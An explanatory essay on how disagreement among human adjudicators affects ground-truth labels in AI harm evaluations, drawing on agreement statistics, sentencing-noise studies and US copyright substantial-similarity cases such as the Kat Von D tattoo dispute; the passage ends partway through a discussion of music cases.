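# Inconsistent human adjudicators as the ground truth for AI harms

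## What ground truth means when people are the only measure

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system produces. Evaluators pick a set of items, usually questions or requests, and collect the system's output for each. They give each output a label, which is a verdict such as "harmful" or "safe", and turn the labels into a score. The ground truth is the set of labels that evaluators treat as correct and score the system against.

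Some labels depend entirely on human judgment rather than on a check that anyone can repeat, and people who look at the same output often reach different verdicts. They may disagree about whether an answer demeans someone, or whether a machine-written story takes too much from an older one. In such cases the ground truth depends on adjudicators. An adjudicator is a person or group whose judgment settles a case, such as a judge, a juror, a jury or a paid annotator.

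### From items to a score

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Several people rate each item, which consists of an output, rating instructions, and answer options such as Yes and No. Evaluators then merge the ratings into one "gold label", which they treat as the truth from then on. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) describes common ways to merge ratings, which include keeping the most frequent label, having the annotators discuss each disagreement, and bringing in an extra annotator to break ties. Under majority rule, an item that five out of five annotators called harmful gets the same label as an item that only three out of five did.

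How the labels become a score depends on the system. A chatbot's score may be the share of its answers that the annotators labelled harmful. For a safety filter, which sorts answers into harmful and safe, the score may be the share of items on which the filter matched the ground truth. A wrong label shifts the chatbot's harm rate, and it can make a correct decision by the filter count as a mistake. Many evaluators now use a model judge, an AI model that gives labels in place of a human adjudicator. They usually test the model judge against human labels first, so the scores still depend on human verdicts.

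If two evaluators disagree about whether a program sorts a list correctly, they can run it on the list. Tests miss faults, but the result of a run doesn't depend on either evaluator's opinion. Evaluators who disagree about whether an AI's output is demeaning have no comparable outside check. They can get a second opinion, ask an expert or take a vote, but each of these is another judgment of the kind already in dispute.

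There is a good deal of middle ground between the two. Kraus and Kroll borrow a scale from earlier work on content analysis. Observable facts, such as how many times a name occurs in a document, are at one end. Image labelling is in the middle, because guidelines can define the categories well but some pictures will still be ambiguous. Tasks such as spotting sexist language are at the other end, because annotators have to draw on their own experience and beliefs. If annotators disagree about a word count, somebody miscounted, but they may disagree about sexist language either because someone was tired and misread the text or because their experience and beliefs differ.

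Courts faced this difficulty long before AI developers did. In a US copyright case, judges or jurors may have to decide whether two works are substantially similar, meaning that the copier took enough protected material to infringe, and no instrument measures how much is enough. Copyright is an instructive example partly because a song's royalties can depend on the verdict, which gives the adjudicators reason to take care. Courts have decided these disputes for decades and have often written down their reasons, whereas an annotation project may leave only labels. Researchers have also run controlled experiments in which many people judge the same pair of works and the experimenter changes one thing at a time.

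### Agreement and kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two adjudicators give the same label. It overstates their consistency when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two annotators, A and B, label the same 100 chatbot answers. Both call 5 answers harmful and 85 safe. A alone calls 5 of the others harmful, and B alone calls the remaining 5 harmful. Their raw agreement is 90%.

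Each annotator has called 10 answers harmful and 90 safe. Had they handed out those labels at random, both would have said "harmful" on 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of answers and both "safe" on 0.90 × 0.90 = 81%. They would have agreed 82% of the time by luck. Kappa is a measure of agreement after subtracting this expected luck, as a fraction of the most that anyone could have achieved beyond it:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

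Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. The correction for chance matters because accuracy alone can be misleading. If we treat A's labels as the ground truth and score B as a safety filter, B is 90% accurate but catches only 5 of the 10 answers that A called harmful. A filter that called every answer safe would also be 90% accurate, but its kappa with A would be 0.

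Kappa has a weakness too, since its value depends on the mix of items. If A and B had agreed on 45 harmful answers and 45 safe ones and disagreed on the last 10, with each calling five of them harmful, raw agreement would again be 90%, but chance agreement would fall to 50% and kappa would rise to 0.80. It would rise because the sample contained more harm, even though the annotators were no more careful. This makes kappas from datasets with very different rates of harm hard to compare.

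Kraus and Kroll advise evaluators to report a statistic from this family instead of percentage agreement. Cohen's kappa, the version above, suits two annotators. Fleiss' kappa covers larger groups where everyone labels every item, and Krippendorff's alpha covers groups where not everyone does.

None of these statistics measures whether the labels are correct. Kraus and Kroll retell how UCLA researchers worked hard to get their coders to agree when sorting television programmes into categories of violence. The coders did agree, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Strict enough instructions can produce high agreement on labels that few viewers would accept.

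### Bias, noise and indeterminacy

Bias is error that pushes adjudicators in the same direction on average. Noise is unwanted scatter among judgments of the same case. In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from their 2021 book *Noise*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors Sibony and Sunstein illustrate the difference with teams of five friends at a shooting range. Each team shares a rifle, and each friend fires one shot. A biased team's shots cluster tightly away from the bull's-eye, perhaps because the gunsight is bent. A noisy team's shots land all over the target, roughly centred on the bull's-eye. A team can also be both biased and noisy.

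The two combine by a simple rule, which Kahneman gives in Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

For example, four people might estimate by eye what percentage of a story's sentences also appear in an older story, and answer 60, 70, 40 and 70. A computer count would give the reference figure, 50.

| Adjudicator | Estimate | Distance from reference (50) | Squared | Distance from mean estimate (60) | Squared |
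|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | +10 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 70 | +20 | 400 | +10 | 100 |
| 3 | 40 | −10 | 100 | −20 | 400 |
| 4 | 70 | +20 | 400 | +10 | 100 |
| Average | 60 | +10 | 250 | 0 | 150 |

The mean squared error is 250. The mean estimate is 10 too high, so bias² is 100, and the scatter around that mean, noise², is 150. Bias² and noise² always add up to the mean squared error, because each person's error is the difference between their estimate and the group's mean plus the difference between that mean and the reference. Squaring that sum also produces a cross term, but it averages to zero because the differences from a mean cancel out.

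Most labels are verdicts rather than numbers, but the same arithmetic works if "harmful" counts as 1 and "safe" as 0. The average label is then the verdict share for "harmful", meaning the proportion of adjudicators who give that verdict on a case. If 70% call an answer harmful and that is the correct label, bias² is 0.3² = 0.09 and noise² is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. They add up to 0.30, the share of adjudicators who were wrong. If "safe" is the correct label, noise² is still 0.21 but bias² is 0.7² = 0.49, and the total is 0.70, which is again the share who were wrong.

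All of this assumes that each case has one correct verdict. A case is indeterminate when the standard permits more than one. Bias and noise are faults in judgments, while indeterminacy comes from the case and the standard together, so it would remain even if every adjudicator were careful and fair. Guerdan and colleagues think rating tasks of this sort are very common. Raters may reasonably disagree about whether a long answer is more helpful than a short one, and whether a remark is toxic can depend on the culture in which someone makes it.

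The usual rating form lets raters tick only one answer. A rater who finds both Yes and No reasonable has to pick one, and that pick looks the same in the data as a firm opinion. Guerdan and colleagues compare this forced choice with a form on which raters tick every option they consider reasonable, which lets them record that the standard didn't settle the answer.

A case is contested when competent adjudicators applying the same standard reach different verdicts. Disagreement is easy to detect but much harder to explain, because different causes can produce the same split. Suppose a chatbot makes a joke about a regional accent, and six out of ten adjudicators call it demeaning. Perhaps the other four skimmed it and would change their minds on a second reading, in which case the split is noise. Perhaps none of the ten comes from the region, and nearly everyone who does would take offence.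 The panel is then biased, provided one accepts the region's own view as the reference. Or perhaps the instructions don't settle whether affectionate teasing counts as demeaning, in which case both verdicts are sound and rereading the joke won't produce agreement.

Gathering more information doesn't always help, either. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2025) uses the term more widely, for any situation in which practitioners have no principled way to choose among methods of obtaining labels. In its example, 1,650 of 2,676 patients resuscitated after cardiac arrest had their life support withdrawn, and nobody can learn whether they would have recovered. That question has a clear meaning but an unknowable answer, whereas the joke has no clear standard to judge it by. The practical problem is much the same, though. Schoeffer and colleagues tried ten methods of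 handling the missing labels, and the resulting models did about equally well on patients whose outcomes were known, so they could not use that performance to decide which labels to trust for the other patients. For 19.6% of the test patients with unknown outcomes, at least one model predicted no chance of recovery while another predicted a chance above 10%.

### The components of noise

Different kinds of noise call for different remedies. Kahneman and colleagues distinguish three kinds, according to slides on the National Academies website. Level noise is variation in overall severity between judges. Pattern noise comes from judges' personal responses to particular crimes and defendants. Occasion noise is variation in one judge's reaction to the same case on different days.

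Two raters can differ in level, meaning how harshly they score overall, or in pattern, meaning how their scores vary from answer to answer. If A scores the harm in two answers at 30 and 50, and B scores them at 50 and 70, then B is harsher by 20 points, and subtracting 20 from B's scores would remove the disagreement. If A gives 30 and 70 while B gives 50 and 50, both average 50, so neither is harsher overall. They still differ by 20 points on each answer, and no adjustment for severity would remove that disagreement.

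The best-known measurement of these components comes from the US federal courts. In autumn 1979, interviewers visited 264 federal district judges and asked them to sentence sixteen hypothetical offenders. Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981), in *Sentence Decisionmaking*, analysed the answers of 208 of the judges. Each case was a card listing seven facts, such as the crime (bank robbery or fraud) and the offender's age and criminal record. The judges could impose any mix of prison, supervision and fine. The average prison term was seven years. Two judges picked at random differed by more than three and a half years on the same case, according to an essay by Kahneman and colleagues that Wladawsky-Berger (2021) quotes.

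Since every judge had the same cards, Clancy and colleagues could divide up the variance in prison time. The facts of the case accounted for 45% of it. Differences in the judges' overall severity (level noise) accounted for 21%. The remaining 34% came from interactions, mostly between judge and case. For example, some judges saw a much wider gap in seriousness between robbery and fraud than others did. Clancy and colleagues did not measure how a single judge changes over time, so they expected disparity in real courts to be larger.

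An earlier experiment shows pattern noise more clearly. In *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*, Partridge and Eldridge (1974) sent identical case reports to 50 federal judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. In 16 of 20 representative cases, the judges did not all agree on whether the offender should go to prison. Partridge and Eldridge also ranked the judges by severity in 13 of the cases and found that very few were consistently harsh or lenient. One judge with an average rank near the middle gave the most lenient sentence in one case and the second most severe in another.

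According to the National Academies slides, pattern noise is the biggest of the three components. The 1979 data support this only in part. Interactions outweigh overall severity for prison time, but when Clancy and colleagues combined prison, supervision and fine into one index of severity, differences between judges explained 65% of the variance and interactions 15%. That index used each judge's own sense of how severe a given sentence is, so it also included disagreement about how to rate severity. The balance between level noise and pattern noise seems to depend a good deal on the measure used.

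A more basic objection is that judges in these experiments had nothing at stake. A busy judge who spends thirty seconds on a card may produce variation that would disappear in a courtroom. Uhl and Pickett (2025), in *Noise in judicial decision-making*, avoided this problem by using a Polish judicial exam, in which candidates spend 390 minutes on a detailed case file and their careers depend on the result. Several hundred candidates sentenced the same offender. The Cambridge Institute of Criminology reports that 54% chose a suspended prison sentence, 30% community service, 9% immediate prison and 5% a fine. Inattention can't explain much of that variation. It remains a concern for AI evaluations, though, where annotators may judge many short items with little at stake in each.

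Some of the scatter in sentencing may be indeterminacy rather than noise. Clancy and colleagues asked the judges what each sentence was for, and in most of the cases no single goal, such as deterrence or rehabilitation, attracted a majority. Judges who wanted to keep an offender off the streets tended to give longer terms than judges who wanted to reform one. Partridge and Eldridge thought it quite possible that every judge had a rational and consistent approach, but that the approaches differed. If the law allows judges to pursue any of these goals, many of the differing sentences were permissible. A defendant still has good reason to object, because the length of the sentence depended on which judge happened to impose it.

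Variation among verdicts can therefore be unwanted even where the standard permits each of them, so a case can be both noisy and indeterminate. Kraus and Kroll instead call disagreement noise when it comes from slips and unclear instructions, and signal when it comes from annotators' own beliefs and experience. They think evaluators should keep and analyse the signal. On their view, much of the stable difference between judges would count as signal. That difference is a defect in a court that has to treat like cases alike, but it may be what an evaluator needs to measure to learn how the public would receive a chatbot's answer.

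### What a single verdict hides

Kahneman and colleagues ask their readers to picture the targets from behind, where the bullet holes are visible but the bull's-eye is not. Readers can still see at a glance which teams are noisy, but not which of two tight clusters is nearer the centre. The same is true of the story estimates, because the noise² of 150 depends only on the four estimates and their mean. If the computer had miscounted and the correct reference figure were 80, noise² would still be 150, but bias² would rise from 100 to 400.

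Evaluators who collect verdicts on demeaning answers can see how much those verdicts vary, but not how far they are from a correct verdict. They can measure noise by giving the same items to several adjudicators, and occasion noise by giving an item to the same adjudicator again some weeks later. To measure bias, they need a reference from elsewhere, such as a panel of experts, a large poll, or the verdicts of the people the answers are about. Each comparison shows how far one group's judgments differ from another's, and an evaluator who calls that difference bias is assuming that the reference group is correct.

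When each item gets only one verdict, even the scatter can't be measured. In an interview reported on Social Science Space, Kahneman said that noise can be identified only in sets of judgments, not in a particular one. He added that bias can be detected in an individual judgment, but he meant a psychological process in the person judging, not the average error in the equation above. A single "harmful" label doesn't show how far the average adjudicator is from the right answer, or whether the next one would agree.

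If the evaluators had hired only annotator A or only annotator B, they would have recorded 10 harmful answers and 90 safe ones, and reported a harm rate of 10%. Anyone comparing the two possible reports would take the matching rates as confirmation, even though each annotator labeled as harmful five answers that the other labeled safe.

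## How copyright law asks whether two works are too similar

A copyright dispute that goes to trial usually gets one verdict, from one jury or judge. The verdict often depends on whether the two works are substantially similar, but courts first decide other questions, most of which have more definite answers.

### The steps of a claim

The Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg* (2026), a dispute over a tattoo, sets out the steps for deciding whether two works are too similar. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, later vacated the opinion to rehear the case, but the steps come from older rulings that still stand.

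A plaintiff must prove that they own a valid copyright, that the defendant copied from their work, and that the copying was "unlawful appropriation", meaning that the defendant's work is substantially similar to the protected parts of the plaintiff's. Even then, a defendant can avoid liability by showing fair use, which permits some copying for purposes such as criticism and parody.

Courts can mostly establish ownership from records, though the work must also be original. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the Supreme Court let a publisher copy names and numbers from a rival's telephone directory because the facts were not original to anyone and putting them in alphabetical order took no creativity.

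Actual copying is a question about past events. Someone who writes a tune without having heard an older one doesn't infringe, however alike the two sound. Some plaintiffs have direct proof of copying, such as an admission. The rest usually show that the defendant had access to their work and that the two works share features that coincidence would not easily explain. If two maps misspell a village's name in the same way, the error is good evidence that one mapmaker copied the other, even though the misspelling has no value in itself. Such similarities help prove copying, whereas substantial similarity concerns how much the defendant took. A defendant who admits copying can therefore still win if the works are not substantially similar.

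### Ideas, expression and filtering

Copyright protects an author's expression of an idea, but the Copyright Act excludes any "idea" or "concept" from protection. Anyone may write about lovers from feuding families, but they may not copy another writer's scenes and dialogue.

In *Pasillas v. McDonald's* (1991), the copyright owner of a man-in-the-moon Halloween mask sued McDonald's over another moon mask. The Motion Picture Association, the film studios' trade body, describes one mask's face as stylish and carefree and the other's as careworn and fatherly in its *Unopposed Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2026) in the tattoo case. McDonald's won because the masks had little in common beyond the underlying idea.

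Ideas are hard to separate from expression because one gradually becomes the other as the description gets more detailed. "A man in the moon" is plainly an idea. As it gains details such as a pointed chin, one raised eyebrow and a crooked smile, the description at some point covers what a particular artist made. "Nobody has ever been able to fix that boundary, and nobody ever can," Judge Learned Hand wrote in 1930.

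Adjudicators also have to set aside stock elements, such as the saloon in a western. Suppose two house plans share nine features out of ten, but all nine are standard in houses of that size, and the second architect drew the tenth differently. An adjudicator who compares the plans as wholes will see a near copy, while one who first filters out the standard features will find that the second architect took nothing protected. The Eleventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, warned in 2008 that even a properly instructed juror would struggle to clear a defendant after seeing that most of one work was a copy of the other.

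Filtering can also remove too much. In *Roth Greeting Cards v. United Card* (1970), a trial judge found no infringement because the phrases on the plaintiff's cards were too common to protect. The Ninth Circuit reversed because the combination of words, artwork and layout was original, even though few of the parts were, and the rival's cards had the same "total concept and feel". Similarly, nobody can own a pose or a camera angle, but copyright protects a photographer's selection and arrangement of them. Adjudicators therefore have to discount the unprotected parts of a work while giving credit for how the author combined them.

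### The lay listener and the two-part test

The classic statement of the lay approach is *Arnstein v. Porter* (1946), in which the songwriter Ira Arnstein claimed that Cole Porter had copied his work in several songs, including "Begin the Beguine". The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, separated the question of whether Porter had copied at all from the question of whether he had taken too much. Musicians could analyze the songs and testify as experts on the first question. The second depended on how the music would strike lay listeners, the audience for popular songs, and experts could testify on it only to help the jury judge how those listeners would react.

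The court's reason was partly economic. Songwriters earn money because the public likes their songs, so copying harms them when it takes what the public likes. Judge Charles Clark dissented, objecting that people appreciate music with the intellect as well as the emotions. When the case went to trial, the jury found for Porter.

The Ninth Circuit created a two-part test in *Sid & Marty Krofft v. McDonald's* (1977). The makers of the children's television series *H.R. Pufnstuf* complained that McDonald's had copied their characters in advertisements featuring a mayor with a cheeseburger for a head. The first part, the extrinsic test, compared the ideas of the two works using a list of specific criteria, and experts could help with the comparison. The second part, the intrinsic test, assessed similarity of expression by the response of an ordinary reasonable person, without expert help. The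 court upheld a verdict against McDonald's even though the characters differed in clothing, colours and mannerisms.

Over the next decade, judges added items such as theme and mood to the extrinsic list. By *Shaw v. Lindheim* (1990), the list covered nearly everything concrete in a work, so the court redefined the extrinsic test as an objective comparison of expression. The intrinsic test became a purely subjective comparison, which the court described as "virtually devoid of analysis". A plaintiff still has to pass both tests.

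| Step or test | What adjudicators decide | Who decides | Expert analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Arnstein*: copying | Whether the defendant copied at all | Usually the jury | Allowed |
| *Arnstein*: improper appropriation | Whether the defendant took too much of what pleases lay listeners | Usually the jury | Only as a guide to how listeners react |
| Extrinsic test | Whether the protected elements are objectively similar | A judge in clear cases, otherwise the jury | Allowed |
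| Intrinsic test | Whether an ordinary person would find the total concept and feel similar | Almost always the jury | Not allowed |

### Where the wording leaves room

Jurors have to decide whose reaction to the works counts. In *Arnstein* it was the audience for popular music, and in *Krofft* the judges stressed the imaginations of children. The usual standard is the "ordinary reasonable observer", who may not notice what a specialist would. A juror who plays jazz might hear two songs as nearly identical and still suspect that most people wouldn't. If this juror votes on personal reaction while another tries to predict the public's, they are answering different questions. Voting on personal reaction also adds pattern noise, since one juror may respond mainly to melody and another to rhythm.

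No rule sets what percentage of a melody or a plot counts as "substantial," and a short passage may matter more than a long one if it is the most distinctive part of the work. Jurors with a low threshold will find infringement more often than jurors with a high one, a difference called level noise.

The standard is also unclear about whether to measure the copied part against the older work or the newer one. Suppose a songwriter takes 8 bars of an original 16-bar tune and adds 100 new bars. The borrowed bars are half of the older tune but only about 7% of the new song. Courts say that a copier can't excuse the taking by pointing to how much of the work is new, so the 50% should matter more. But a juror who compares the overall feel of the two songs will be listening mostly to new material.

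Two jurors could thus agree about every shared note, follow their instructions carefully and still vote differently. Some of this disagreement is noise that better instructions would reduce, and some is indeterminacy, because the wording is compatible with both votes.

### A traced tattoo of Miles Davis

In 1989 the photographer Jeffrey Sedlik took a portrait of the jazz trumpeter Miles Davis making a "Shh!" gesture. Sedlik arranged Davis's fingers to represent a series of musical notes, styled his hair and chose the lighting. In 2017 the tattoo artist Katherine Von Drachenberg, known on television as Kat Von D, used the portrait for a free tattoo on a friend's arm. She traced the photograph on a light box, made a stencil and inked the tattoo with the photograph hanging alongside. Her shop described the result on social media as "100% exactly the same as the reference".

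Sedlik sued, and the case went to trial in January 2024. Nobody disputed that Sedlik owned the copyright or that Von Drachenberg had copied the photograph. The jurors examined the tattoo on the friend's arm and found that it, a preparatory sketch and four social media posts were not substantially similar to the photograph. Four other posts showed the photograph itself, so Von Drachenberg conceded that they were similar, but the jury found them to be fair use.

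Von Drachenberg had agreed in testimony that the tattoo's main features were "very similar" to the photograph. She also described changes, such as extra waves and highlights in the hair that gave a sense of movement, and she had left out the black background and some other details. On appeal, Sedlik argued that the works shared a mood of melancholy and movement. The two sides therefore disagreed about whether movement was a difference or a similarity, and comparing the works' "feel" gives jurors no way to decide.

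The jury instructions were little help. The trial judge told the jurors that copyright doesn't protect ideas or concepts, but also told them to compare the works' "total concept and feel".

Sedlik asked the trial judge to set the verdict aside, but the judge refused. The judge was reluctant to overrule a jury on the intrinsic test, which concerns how the works strike an ordinary person. For the extrinsic test, the judge inferred that the jury thought Von Drachenberg had copied only unprotected elements. On January 2, 2026, three appeal judges upheld the verdict on the intrinsic test, saying that they could not second-guess a jury on it. They did not examine the extrinsic test. The jurors gave no reasons, so nobody can tell whether they thought Sedlik had failed one test or both.

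Two of the three judges, Kim Wardlaw and Anthony Johnstone, wrote that precedent forced them to uphold a result they thought wrong. Without that precedent, they would have found that the tattoo infringed. Wardlaw had said at the July 2025 hearing that the jury's view "kind of defies rationality", as Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Raises Doubts About Kat Von D Tattoo Copyright Win* (2025) reported.

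The judges may have disagreed with the jury partly because they had a different standard in mind. Wardlaw wanted a test that filters out unprotected elements and ignores overall feel. The judges had also seen only pictures of the tattoo, so this isn't a simple case of adjudicators disagreeing about the same two works.

### The case against the intrinsic test

Wardlaw mainly objects that the test conflicts with the statute. Copyright doesn't cover concepts, and a work's "feel" may come from parts that nobody owns. Ordinary observers can also miss real copying, especially between media they don't know well. A photograph and a tattoo may almost never have the same feel, even when one closely follows the other. Tattoo artists who filed a brief in the case thought the change of medium explained every difference they saw between the works.

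Johnstone added that "a jury's job is to find facts, not feelings." Because jurors get an empty standard and no experts to help them apply it, Johnstone argued, different juries might reach opposite conclusions on the same evidence.

Johnstone also objected that courts can correct a jury's mistake only when it favors the plaintiff. A defendant wrongly found to infringe can appeal under the extrinsic test, and judges can filter out the unprotected elements, but a plaintiff who wrongly loses has no comparable route. According to Johnstone, the Ninth Circuit has never reversed a no-infringement verdict under the intrinsic test. Before trial, a judge can also use the extrinsic test to end a weak case in the defendant's favor, while a plaintiff with a strong case nearly always has to face a jury.

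Suppose there are 200 trials, and the defendant took too much in exactly half of them. Juries get 20 of each half wrong, so their mistakes favour neither side. Appeal judges then correct 15 of the 20 mistaken infringement verdicts and none of the 20 mistaken no-infringement verdicts. Total mistakes fall from 40 to 25, but 20 of those now favour defendants. The verdicts are more accurate overall, but they are also biased. An AI developer who rechecked every "harmful" label and none of the "safe" ones could likewise make the labels more accurate while biasing the harm rate downwards.

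The intrinsic test can hurt defendants as well, because jurors may punish someone for borrowing a concept that was free to use. The law professor Eric Goldman called the test "a dumpster fire" in Bloomberg Law's *Tattoo Copyright Case Sparks Calls to Replace ‘Similarity’ Test* (2026), but expected replacing it to make more plaintiffs lose. Johnstone thought the test favoured defendants overall. Both may be right, since Johnstone was mainly concerned with how cases proceed and Goldman with what jurors can consider.

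### The case for keeping it

On June 9, 2026, Chief Judge Murguia (2026) vacated the panel's opinion in *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg* after a majority of the court's active judges voted to rehear the case. The order left the jury's verdict in place. Eleven judges sit for such a rehearing, according to PetaPixel's *Rare Full Court Rehearing Granted in Copyright Case* (2026). Bloomberg Law counted only 15 cases that the court took up this way in 2025.

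The Motion Picture Association asked the court to keep the intrinsic test but change its wording. Its members, which include Disney and Netflix, both bring and defend copying suits, so they have less reason than most to want a test that favours one side. The association took no position on whether the tattoo infringed.

Their main argument is that audiences experience a film or a song as a whole. An analysis that checks each element separately can miss what a copier took, as it might have in *Krofft*, where the individual costumes and characters differed but the combination was close. The association adds that courts and studios have relied on the two-part test for nearly fifty years, and that Congress could have changed it but didn't. It also argues that a case about a tattooed portrait is a poor basis for rewriting a test that covers films and novels, and that one jury may well have made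 a mistake without the test being at fault.

The point about whole works is strong, and *Roth* supports it. The association's claim that the test works in the vast majority of cases has much less support. Its examples are *Krofft* and the moon masks, and in the masks case judges made the comparison themselves instead of sending it to a jury. The test also has so little content that it is hard to show a jury misapplied it.

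The association would replace "total concept and feel" with "artistic effect" or "artistic impression", which would remove the conflict with the statute's exclusion of concepts. But jurors would still have no threshold for similarity and would still have to guess whose impression counts.

### What could replace it

Sedlik's lawyers want an objective test based on the elements of each work, according to Glaser Weil's *Ninth Circuit Accepts En Banc Review in Sedlik Copyright Case*. In a version outlined in Law Disrupted's *Major Change in Copyright Law?*, judges would rule on which elements copyright protects before the case reaches a jury. The jurors would then decide only whether the defendant copied those elements.

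This would settle much of the uncertainty about what to compare and leave a record of which elements counted, so that appeal judges could see where a verdict might have gone wrong. But judges can disagree about what copyright protects, and someone would still have to decide how much copying is too much. Mark Lezama, a lawyer interviewed by Bloomberg Law, suggested borrowing a filtering test from the Second Circuit, but warned that a court that dissects a work can overlook the original arrangement of its parts. The Motion Picture Association pointed out that the Second Circuit also looks at "total concept and feel". Goldman doubted that any wording would resolve the borderline cases.

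At a hearing on September 29, 2026, Sedlik's counsel urged the larger panel to end the intrinsic test, according to Law360's *En Banc 9th Circ. Mulls Copyright Test Change In Tattoo Case*. On October 22, the Ninth Circuit upheld another jury's verdict for the defendants, in a suit over the Apple TV show *Servant*, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Affirms Verdict Clearing Shyamalan Of Infringement*. As of early December, there was no reported decision in Sedlik's case.

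## What decided music and literary cases show about consistency

A jury and two of the judges who reviewed its verdict disagreed about the Miles Davis tattoo, but a single case can't show how often adjudicators disagree. Several researchers have looked for broader patterns by counting opinions, the documents in which judges explain their rulings.

### Asay's count of 1,005 opinions

*An Empirical Study of Copyright's Substantial Similarity Test* (Asay, 2022) reports the largest count. Law professor Clark Asay searched the legal database Westlaw for federal copyright cases from 1978 to April 2020 that mentioned substantial similarity. The search left 6,368 cases, too many to read, so Asay randomly sampled 2,070. About half mentioned the test only in passing. The other 974 contained 1,005 opinions that applied it, roughly a third of all such opinions on Westlaw.

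Coders recorded each opinion's court, year, type of work, stage of the case, tests and outcome. They trained with a 24-page manual, and Asay dropped those who did badly on a practice set. At least two people coded each opinion independently and then settled their differences. Asay doesn't report how often they initially disagreed. Many annotation projects use the same process, and they often omit this figure too.

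Asay separated whether the defendant copied at all from whether the defendant took too much protected material. Plaintiffs won on copying in 76% of the opinions that decided it. Just over half of those opinions considered only whether the defendant had access to the older work. On whether the defendant took too much, plaintiffs won in 445 of 913 opinions, or 49%, and defendants won in 55%. The percentages add up to more than 100 because a judge sometimes rejects motions from both sides, and Asay then counted a win and a loss for each. On the final outcome, plaintiffs won 46% of the time and defendants 57%.

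Judges had no standard way of deciding how much copying was too much. The most popular test, the "ordinary observer", appeared in 28% of the opinions that decided the question. The Ninth Circuit's extrinsic-intrinsic test appeared in 24%, and almost as many opinions named no test. Of the opinions that did apply a test, 65% combined at least two, and a few combined seven or eight. Courts within the same circuit also varied. Even in the Ninth Circuit, the most uniform, only 64% of opinions used the extrinsic-intrinsic test.

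Some of this variety may be only in the wording. Asay counted "ordinary observer" and "ordinary reasonable person" as separate tests, although many judges probably mean the same thing by them. An earlier study by the law professor Daryl Lim sorted every test into three categories and found that judges rarely used more than one. How inconsistent judges look therefore depends partly on how finely the researcher divides the tests.

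Asay also recorded whether judges discussed the limits of copyright, such as the rule that ideas and facts are free to use. When judges discussed at least one limit, defendants won on whether they had taken too much 68% of the time, and plaintiffs won 35% of the time. When judges discussed none, plaintiffs won 67% of the time and defendants 34%.

Asay points out that judges may discuss the limits on copyright protection mainly in cases where the defendant copied something unprotected, and defendants would win those cases anyway. The pattern therefore doesn't show that judges find infringement because they forget to filter out unprotected material. The stage of the case could also produce part of the pattern. A judge who refuses to dismiss a suit may write only that the complaint is plausible, and Asay counted that as a win for the plaintiff. To find out whether discussing the limits changes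 verdicts, a researcher would have to give the same dispute to two groups of judges and remind only one group of the limits.

### Music, books and the stage of the case

Nearly 47% of the opinions concerned summary judgment, in which a judge decides a case without a trial because the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to resolve. Another 22% concerned motions to dismiss, which ask whether the plaintiff would have a valid claim even if everything in the complaint were true. Requests for injunctions made up a little under 15%, and trials before a judge alone about 6%. Only three opinions came from jury trials, because judges rarely write opinions when a jury decides the case.

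Asay's figures therefore describe decisions by judges, mostly before trial, and contain almost nothing about jurors. Asay doesn't give win rates for each stage, but notes that defendants did better than plaintiffs on motions to dismiss.

The plaintiff's medium was music in a little over 8% of the opinions, or about 85 in four decades, and books or other texts in about 29%. Asay reports no overall win rate for either group. Writers who sued over a film or television programme account for roughly 110 of the opinions, and they won only about 10% of the time. Many were aspiring authors who had sent scripts to several producers or talked to a studio executive.

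Older counts also show plaintiffs doing badly. Katherine Lippman, then a law student, collected 234 federal appeals decided between 1923 and 2011. Courts found infringement in 32.3% of them, according to *Lippman (2013)*, an entry in Copyright Evidence, an online catalogue of copyright research. Owners of literary works won about a quarter of their cases. Music's share of the cases rose from 12.5% in 1997–2002 to 19.5% in 2003–2008. Even on procedural rulings, such as whether a case could continue, plaintiffs won only 23% of the time in Lim's study of 242 opinions from 2010 to 2019. Lim blamed the low rate on judges who decide cases before a jury can hear them.

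Asay traces much of the gap to Lim's use of only published opinions. Judges tend to publish an opinion when the ruling changes the law or attracts public interest. When Asay looked only at published opinions from the same decade, plaintiffs won 35% of the time on the question of taking too much, compared with 49% in the full sample. The choice of which opinions to count can therefore make plaintiffs look much weaker or stronger.

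Lippman and Eric Rogers, another student, analyzed nearly the same cases but disagreed about whether the choice of test matters. Lippman concluded that plaintiffs' chances were about the same under each test. Rogers recoded 230 of the appeals and found that plaintiffs did better under the extrinsic-intrinsic test and worse under tests built around filtering, according to Copyright Evidence's *Rogers (2013)*. Neither result shows how the choice of test affects verdicts, because nobody assigned the tests at random. For example, courts developed the best-known filtering test for software, so a low win rate under it could be due to the kind of case rather than the test.

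### Three songs and their changing answers

Counting opinions treats each ruling as a separate event. Following one dispute through the courts shows how different adjudicators judged the same two works, and three famous music cases in the Ninth Circuit make this possible.

In *Williams v. Gaye*, Marvin Gaye's family claimed that Robin Thicke and Pharrell Williams's 2013 hit "Blurred Lines" copied Gaye's "Got to Give It Up". The family's copyright covered the sheet music, which contained the lyrics but only some of the recording's musical features, according to *Paying the Piper*, an article in *The Review of Litigation*. The trial judge therefore kept Gaye's recording from the jury. The two sides' musicologists disagreed about nearly everything else, and the judge left the jury to choose between them. In 2015 the jury found that Thicke and Williams had infringed.

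The Ninth Circuit upheld the verdict in 2018 by two votes to one. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, dissenting, thought the songs differed in melody, harmony and rhythm, and that the verdict let the family own a musical style. The majority didn't say she was wrong about the music. It asked only whether any evidence supported the verdict, because Thicke and Williams's lawyers had failed to ask the trial judge, before the jury began deliberating, to rule that the evidence was too weak.

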